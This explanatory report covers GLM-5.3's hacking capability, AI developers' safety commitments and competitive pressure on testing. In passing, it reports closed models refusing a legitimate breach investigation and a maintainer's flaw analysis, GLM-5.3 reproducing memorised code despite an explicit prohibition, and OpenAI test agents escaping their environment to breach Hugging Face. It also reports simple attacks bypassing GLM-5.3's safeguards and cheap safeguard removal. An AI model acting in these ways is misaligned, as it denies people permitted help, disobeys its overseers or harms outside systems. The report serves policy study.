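Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Mythos Preview, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 scored zero.

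An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This session is more worrying than the benchmark scores because the model could not have copied a known solution.

Irregular's results, published in late October, show more clearly how GLM-5.3 compared with the newest closed models. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model had to plan an attack, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed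 nine of ten. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models of the spring but was still well behind those of the autumn.

#### The safeguards

Fasano and colleagues found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

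Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so it benefits if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. This conflict of interest matters less for its capability results, because CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, and a company gains little prestige by showing that a free model nearly matches its own restricted one. The safeguard results need more caution because Anthropic chose the attacks, and it is not very surprising that they failed against a service Anthropic designed and can keep adjusting.

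Still, in independent tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and CAISI had seen the same behaviour from GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. If Z.ai delayed the weights mainly to teach the model to refuse, the delay seems to have achieved very little. Z.ai could fairly reply that a model can't tell a security tester's request from a criminal's, and that a model that refused all of Irregular's tasks would be useless to testers. If so, refusal training could not have made these weights safe to publish, with or without a two-week delay.

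The percentages matter most for people with no special skill. Anyone more determined can remove the safeguards altogether. Vonk reports that this costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a small sum for a criminal group.

#### A score that rose from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reported that GLM-5.3 was worse at hacking than its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

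On 2 October the institute had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which concluded that advanced attack-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for five weeks, so the institute ran it on ExploitBench too, giving it one attempt at each of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

The staff found in the records that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the software connecting the model to the test handled the model's reasoning. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, without any retraining. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage in eight tasks, and in seven of those it could make the target run any code. Opus 4.8 reached that stage in one task and GLM-5.2 in none.

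This is an unusually clear example of the old problem of elicitation. The first score was so low that the institute looked for a mistake. If the faulty settings had only halved the score, to about 4 points, GLM-5.3 would still have looked slightly better than GLM-5.2, and the institute might have had no reason to check. Z.ai's own result was equivalent to about 8.7 points and CAISI's to about 9.8, though CAISI took the best of three attempts. A developer's own scores usually deserve suspicion, but here all three testers got roughly the same result once the test worked.

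The full run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 a task, and took 74 hours of computing time. The institute cautions that it tested V8 alone, without the other defences of a real browser, and used known flaws that may have appeared in the model's training data.

Irregular found direct evidence of that second problem. It reviewed the test runs in which GLM-5.3 successfully spotted flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of them, the model had used original code it remembered from training, which helped it notice the changes. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. Part of the model's apparent skill at finding flaws may therefore be memory, and it might do less well on a company's private software. Irregular has seen the same behavior in closed models, so it affects comparisons between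 models less than claims about what any of them would do in a real attack.

### The same base model, two months later

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes "every gain" to post-training. Comparing the two is a rare natural experiment, because most new models differ from their predecessors in size, data and design at once. The table gives the results from the *GLM-5.3* model card.

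| Test | GLM-5.2, June | GLM-5.3, August |
|---|---|---|
| **CyberGym:** finding and confirming flaws in code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| **ExploitBench:** building attacks on V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| **ExploitGym:** attacks built within two hours, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
| **ExploitGym:** attacks built within six hours | 39 | 130 |
| **Terminal Bench 3.0:** general work at a command line | 4.6% | 28.3% |

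The CyberGym score changed least, partly because GLM-5.2 was already solving more than three-quarters of the tasks. The large gains came in building attacks, which takes many steps, so a model that loses track is likely to fail. The score on Terminal Bench, which is not specifically a hacking test, rose sixfold. Much of the new hacking ability therefore probably came from getting better at long tasks in general, and specialised practice added to it.

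OpenAI's specialised training had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, but the model was already bad at long tasks before this training. Z.ai started with a stronger model and trained it on a larger and more varied set of tasks, most of them ordinary software work. The two cases suggest that a test with malicious fine-tuning can badly underestimate how much further training can improve a dangerous skill if the testers train the model only on that skill.

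CAISI's July assessment still describes the GLM-5.2 of June well, but within weeks it was out of date as a guide to what people might soon do with those weights. In the terms of the earlier formula, CAISI measured *T*, the tested capability. The enhancement, *E*, turned out to be 30 points on ExploitBench by Z.ai's scores, which is larger than *T*. Even very careful prompting in July would not have found all of those points, because the model did not yet have the abilities.

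#### Could an outsider have done it?

Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from 16 June and, in principle, train it further. Few people could have done so as well as Z.ai, because the company knew how it had trained the model so far, had its own training software and ran its own computing clusters. Z.ai does not give the cost of the extra training in the model card. A person with one rented server could not have repeated that training, since even running a model of this size is hard. Cornelißen reports that the full version takes up about 1,500 gigabytes and the most heavily compressed version 217.

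Most criminal groups with a seven-figure budget would probably fail, or get a fraction of the gain. They would have to assemble thousands of practice tasks, with a reliable way to check each result, and keep a difficult training process stable on a very large model. OpenAI's researchers had the expertise to do this and still got little from gpt-oss. A state or another AI company might well succeed.

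However, the expertise is getting easier to find. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai could not build enough practice environments by hand, so it had AI agents build some of them and help with the grading. Outsiders can use AI agents too.

After 28 August, it no longer mattered for nearly all attackers whether they could have made the stronger model themselves. Someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June and did no further work could have had the stronger model for free 73 days later. An estimate of what "an outside adversary" can add to a model therefore needs to include what other developers will add and then give away. OpenAI left this out when it imagined its attacker for gpt-oss, which was reasonable because nobody can predict another company's releases, but other developers' additions may still be the largest part of the estimate.

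The reassurance from Kimi K3's test results also became outdated in the same few weeks. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article replied that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had not managed to run its own code in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. GLM-5.3 did so in seven when the Japanese institute tested it with the right settings.

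### The case for open defence tools

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and should not depend on a few closed providers for access. It wrote that an "open world" also needs "an open shield". The company started a programme to audit selected open-source projects with its models.

The best evidence for this view comes from an incident at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability on ExploitGym when the agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate after the guardrails on leading American models led them to decline. CAISI had criticised GLM-5.2 for its weak safeguards. The incident suggests that closed models and capability tests can carry risks of their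 own, since OpenAI's test caused the breach and closed developers' safeguards hindered the investigation.

Cornelißen mentions another case like Hugging Face's, in which a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software. Open weights solve two problems for a company in the middle of a breach, which can't spend a week applying for verified access and may not want to send its internal records to an outside service.

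Open weights are less necessary for the other kind of defence, searching large amounts of software for flaws before attackers do. Z.ai's partners found 2,436 vulnerabilities while the weights were still private, and Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview. Restricted access works for this as long as the developer chooses enough partners, including some that maintain widely used software. The case for open weights is strongest for organisations that were not chosen as partners.

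Cost also limits who benefits. Cornelißen calculates that a computer costing a little over €10,000 can just about hold a moderately compressed copy of GLM-5.3, and most small security teams would do better with a hosted service. Cornelißen finds the cost reassuring about attackers, because anyone who can afford the hardware could have bought access to a closed model for $20. But the main attraction of downloaded weights is that no provider can refuse a request or ban the user, as Cornelißen concedes. Attackers may not have to pay for the hardware, since the Japanese institute cites reports of attackers who installed open-weight models on cloud machines they had broken into.

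The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence for his view, because some of the warnings implied rapid and visible damage. But a month is short, and victims seldom know which model an attacker used. The rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported began in September, just after the release, which suggests a link but does not establish one.

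A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, takes the argument further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments assume everyone will soon have a model like Mythos and put their effort into better security. That forecast is plausible in the long term, but it is weaker as a reason not to delay releases, because the recommended security work takes time and a delay is one of the few ways to provide it.

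### Lower thresholds for open release

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which uses the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice. Its central rule is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. Developers of closed models can set a higher threshold because access controls and monitoring reduce some of the risk. Published weights have neither protection and are available to every kind of attacker at once.

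Under the framework, developers weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three exceeds what society could withstand. A model could therefore be unacceptable to release until most companies have improved their defences. This is sensible in principle, but a developer publishes weights to the whole world, and a risk that a large bank can withstand may be far too much for a small hospital. Tse and colleagues don't say whose resilience developers should use to judge a release.

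The result of this weighing places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from versions that others strip or maliciously fine-tune | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring through the channels available |
| **Yellow** | The risk is tolerable only with further protections from the developer and from hosting sites | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates the weights |
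| **Red** | The model crosses a "red line", meaning an outcome that the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release |

Tse and colleagues call for tests with malicious fine-tuning. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, post-training methods, tools or the form of release. GLM-5.3 shows why repeating tests is worthwhile, since a developer who reused the June results on the grounds that the base model was unchanged would have missed nearly everything that mattered.

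The framework gives no scores for assigning models to zones, and it does not state which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in. The two-week delay and the vetted partners suggest the yellow zone. But Z.ai then published the full weights, and according to the framework, access restrictions become obsolete at that point. To justify full publication under its own rules, Z.ai would have to have judged the model green, meaning that the risk was broadly acceptable even from a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards and trained further for attacks. That judgment would be hard to reconcile with what CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular found. The *GLM-5.3* model card reports only the published model's performance and gives no results for an altered version.

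The framework also offers little evidence for its own example. It says Z.ai published the weights only after safety evaluations were complete, but cites a statement Z.ai made on 14 August, two weeks before publication. The statement shows what Z.ai intended, but not what the evaluations found or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

These are faults in a first version, and Z.ai deserves some credit for writing down a standard that its own releases may fail. Taken literally, the standard is demanding, because Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. Z.ai is such an actor, and by August it had brought GLM-5.2's base model to 54.4% on ExploitBench. By that measure, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June without any hacking scores, needed the scrutiny that Z.ai gave only to its August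 model.

Z.ai could not have known the figure in June without first doing the extra training. A developer that wanted to follow the rule strictly might therefore publish each set of weights one generation late, after training the successor and learning how capable the base model could become. This would test enhancement far better than any simulated attack, and it would use training the company already planned to do. But the delay would have left Z.ai without a new open-weight model in June, a month before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

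## Company promises to test, and how competition weakens them

Z.ai's framework joined a set of written promises that companies began making in 2023. That July, seven American companies told the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with the help of independent experts. Anthropic published the first detailed policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

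Nine of the twelve policies cover when and how often the company tests, but only seven include an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Testing takes staff time and perhaps a few weeks, but a company that halts may lose a product. Competition has mostly weakened the promises to halt.

### Clauses about competitors

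*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies measure the risk of their models partly against competitors' models. Some state this openly, and others only imply it.

The clauses that let companies loosen their restrictions because of other developers have become broader. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause, but the company added one in April 2025. The table compares the wording that Williams and colleagues collected in October 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

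| Company and date of policy | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do | Conditions it sets itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections, so that it poses a serious risk | Lower the protections it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Develop or release a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections | Adjust its own protections in that field | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
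| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Offer a public model with similar capabilities and weaker security | Adjust its recommended security levels | None in the clause |
| **Meta, February 2025** | Make the same attack possible with another model | Treat its own model as below the critical threshold | None, because the comparison is part of the threshold |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Fortune (2025) summarised it as saying that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This summary is harsher than the clause itself, which allows OpenAI to relax its protections only if they stay stronger than the rival's. The clause was still a large change, because OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk".

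Meta's version is the easiest to miss. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if an attack "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day and both apply this test, neither model crosses the threshold, because an attacker could have used the other one.

### Measuring risk against a rival

The reasoning behind the clauses is somewhat persuasive. Strong protections do little if an adversary can get an equally capable model without them. They also cost money, and the company may lose customers to a careless rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This may well be true, but a company that only wanted to keep selling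 could make the same argument, and outsiders can't easily check it.

The choice of baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose a company limits each of its models to a 2% yearly chance of contributing to a serious attack. Its new model carries a 1% chance with strong protections and a 6% chance with weak ones. A rival then releases a similar model that carries a 5% chance. In absolute terms, weak protections are still unacceptable because 6% exceeds the company's limit. But relative to the rival's model, they look almost harmless. If the same attackers would use whichever model is easier to misuse, weakening the protections raises the total chance only from 5% to 6%.

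The increase is that small only if the same attackers would use either model. If the two models attracted different people, acting independently, the total chance would rise from about 6% to almost 11%. Williams and colleagues suggest that attackers might not switch to the rival's model because they don't know it is dangerous, find it harder to run, or do better with both models than with either alone. The added harm is clearer for ordinary users. Bad medical advice, for instance, hurts more people when more people use a poorly protected model, whatever rivals offer.

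To use a competitor clause properly, a company would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own protections would add little risk. Companies often struggle to establish how capable their own models are, and rivals keep many details of their protections secret. Williams and colleagues found no policy that explains how a company would show these things. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

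Mistakes in these assessments could drive protections down even if every company kept its word. Suppose that company A's protections rate 10 on some scale and company B's rate 9. Each follows a rule like OpenAI's and stays one point above its estimate of the other, but each underestimates the other by two points. A thinks B is at 7 and lowers its protections to 8. B then thinks A is at 6 and drops to 7. Then A thinks B is at 5 and drops to 6, and so on. With accurate estimates, neither company would have lowered its protections.

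A developer that has promised nothing can also set the baseline for everyone else. This is more likely when its models are open-weight, because anyone can remove their safeguards. Since August 2026, a company whose closed model is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to GLM-5.3's weaker protections. That argument would be hard to dispute if the only concern were marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. But if every company in that position acted on it, closed models would become about as easy to misuse as open ones.

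### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if its protections were inadequate for a model's capabilities. On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment.

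Anthropic kept the protections it already had and promised to maintain those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. But it moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by saying that tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened its public case.

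The company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and said that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

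The old promise may also have made the tests less trustworthy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because a different finding could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a strict if-then promise gives a company a reason not to find dangerous capabilities, and that reason is stronger when finding them would hurt the company more.

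#### How critics responded

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but came to support most of it. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, so the promise to pause had always been conditional. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to retain a promise the company would not follow. They still worry that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

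Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, blamed the companies for the race between them. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, which cites a collective action problem as its reason for changing its policy, although it did endorse SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

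#### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them. This helps people outside the company, who would learn nothing about risk from a promise to pause until the company acted on it.

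In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to delay models in two cases. If it has a clear lead over all competitors, it will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay such a model if all its leading competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies when one leading competitor is careless. Anthropic thought this situation likely enough to rewrite the policy for it, but wrote in July 2026 that it had not yet arisen.

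The bar for "highly capable" is also very high. Roughly, the model would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or AI would have to double the pace of its own progress. A model that excelled only at breaking into computers would not qualify. The old policy had placed hacking under assessment without making it a formal category, and Anthropic removed it from the policy in February.

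Six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one of several models that companies held back in 2026 despite competition. Anthropic had always been free to do this, and in April it added a sentence to the policy to make that clear. The loss of the promise therefore did not stop Anthropic from holding models back, but it made it harder for outsiders to object if the company decides not to next time.

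### Grades for nine companies

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic's case is the clearest of the four, because the company removed its promise and said so. For OpenAI, a reviewer pointed to its updated framework, which lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. In December 2025, METR still counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. OpenAI, at least, seems to have weakened its promise rather than dropped it.

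The index grades nine companies. The table shows their overall results, with scores out of 4.3, and their results in the two fields closest to testing.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| **OpenAI** | C or C+ (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
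| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | F |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI has two grades because the index gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text. Of the three failing companies, one is American, one Chinese and one French. Z.ai's grade predates both GLM-5.3 and the framework the company wrote with Concordia AI.

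The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the fields they knew and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each field and then averaged the six fields. It did not publish individual reviewers' grades, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

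This method rewards disclosure. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would score badly, while one that exaggerated its tests might score well, because the institute couldn't verify what companies told it. The institute also isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Those indicators don't count towards the grades for risk assessment or safety frameworks.

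Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can decide how to fine-tune them and which controls to add. This is a reasonable reply to complaints about missing safeguards, but not to an F for risk assessment, because customers choosing controls need to know what the model can do, and Mistral is best placed to find out.

The reviewers found that, even among the leading companies, none had run trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company.

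### Disputes over particular releases

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. Researchers at competing companies objected, including Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the release reckless. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI did not give the results until it published a model card in August. The critics worked for rivals, but they were asking for something their own employers routinely publish. If xAI did run the tests, they may have informed its own decision, but for six weeks nobody else could learn anything from them.

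At the time, xAI had published only a draft of its safety framework, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. It finished the framework in August, six months after its own deadline, with an unusually clear commitment not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A precise threshold makes a breach easy to see but doesn't prevent one if the company decides which models the threshold covers.

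Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change or break their safety policies. The group's complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, concerns what OpenAI promised in its safety framework. The model was the first that OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification required safeguards to stop the model itself from acting against the wishes of its developer or users. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

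OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI may have intended what it described, but its reading makes a safeguard depend on a capability that the company can't reliably measure, and allows release when the company is unsure whether a model has that capability. No independent body could decide whether the safeguards were required before the model came out.

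Google was in a dispute over whether its existing tests still applied after an update. It had promised new tests after any material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a difficult puzzle benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said that Google had run additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, but Gallagher cites no confirmation from Google.

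Companies can also shorten their tests without breaking a promise to test. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers of o3 less than a week, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. The Decoder notes that reports of the shorter reviews came out shortly before the framework update in which OpenAI added the competitor clause.

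Automation works well for benchmarks that a computer can score, but poorly for finding out what a skilled person can get from a model, which takes longer. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that this slower work matters most when a model is near a threshold. OpenAI later justified publishing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that o3 was below the High threshold.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple mathematical model to show why developers might take risks they would rather avoid. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team *i* has a capability *c*ᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of

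*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ

wins the race. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the result is a disaster for every team.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

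Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each does best by choosing

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A high *μ* increases it, because skill then decides the race more than cutting corners does.

Now suppose there are two teams and both know both capabilities. The leader can afford

*s* = lead / *e*

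again up to 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the other team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, teams that know neither team's capability choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. When the teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%. The paper's most surprising result was that teams that know more about each other's capabilities can take more risk.

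Published capability tests give developers this kind of information. A developer that learns from a benchmark that it is only a few months behind may decide that a shortcut is worth taking. But the model concerns knowledge of capabilities, and its teams cannot make agreements. Knowing how carefully a rival is testing could instead make developers more careful, if it let each one make its own care depend on the other's.

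Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that a race has one winner and that only the winner's safety matters. That may describe a race to build a system powerful enough to end the competition. It describes ordinary releases poorly, because many companies sell AI models at once and an attacker can use the one that came second. They also treat safety purely as a delay, although strong safety can attract customers. Their model shows how competition could make sensible teams reckless, but its percentages are not estimates of the danger from any real company.

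### Two companies and a penalty

A smaller game shows what might change the outcome. Companies A and B each decide whether to test a new model properly or skip the tests. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, minus each company's share of the losses if an untested model causes harm.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 30, B gets 120 |
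| **A skips** | A gets 120, B gets 30 | A gets 60, B gets 60 |

If B tests, A earns 120 by skipping testing and 100 by testing. If B skips, A earns 60 by skipping and 30 by testing. A therefore earns more by skipping in either case, and the same is true for B. Both skip and earn 60 each, although each would earn 100 if both tested.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to slowing AI development in general. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow the pace of development. The signatories acknowledged that no company could bear the consequences of slowing down alone.

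A large enough penalty makes testing the better choice for a company. Suppose a company that skips testing has probability *q* of being caught by a regulator, which then fines it *F* million dollars. The expected penalty is *q* × *F* million dollars.

| Expected penalty | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| **Below 20** | Both skip, as before |
| **Between 20 and 30** | Each tests if it expects the other to test, and skips if it expects the other to skip |
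| **Above 30** | Both test, whatever they expect |

If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $60 million to ensure that both companies test. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million per violation, which would not change either company's decision in this game even if the regulator caught every company that skipped testing. Legal duties to test, such as those in the EU's AI Act, help to the extent that they raise the expected penalty above what a company gains by skipping testing.

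In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the companies believe about each other. A credible outside check could move them from the bad outcome to the good one without raising the fine.

Verification can even work without a fine, if each company can see what the other is doing and respond. Suppose A skips and B stops testing as soon as it finds out. A then earns at a rate of 120 until B responds and 60 afterwards. If A's advantage lasts for a fraction *t* of the product's life, skipping earns

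120*t* + 60(1 − *t*)

This is more than 100 only if *t* is greater than two thirds. If B finds out sooner, A does better by testing from the start.

A competitor clause can serve as B's threat in this version of the game. A rival has less to gain by dropping its protections if it expects others to drop theirs in response. This is a better argument for such clauses than the companies usually give. But the threat works only if companies can judge each other accurately. If B wrongly concludes that A has skipped testing, B stops testing, A stops in response, and both end up at 60 though neither meant to cheat. At present, companies mostly judge their rivals by what the rivals choose to publish. Gallagher suggests learning from financial auditing, in which a specialist non-profit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the non-profit.

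The game assumes that companies suffer much of the harm from skipping tests, which is optimistic. If most of the harm falls on other people, each company might earn 110 when both skip tests and 100 when both test. The companies would then have no dilemma, and an agreement to verify each other's tests would not help the public, because neither company would want to enforce it. Only an outside penalty or liability for the harm would give them a reason to test.

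The game also leaves out developers beyond the regulator's reach. Even if a fine makes A and B test, an attacker can still download an untested model from a third company.

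## Claude Mythos Preview and other models held back in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. No written promise required the company to hold the model back, as it had removed hacking from its safety policy six weeks earlier. A company that waits alone may also lose business to competitors.

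Anthropic had not built a specialised hacking model. It attributed the ability to general skill at programming and reasoning. Over a few weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash any machine running it
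- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
- several flaws in the core of Linux, which the model combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine

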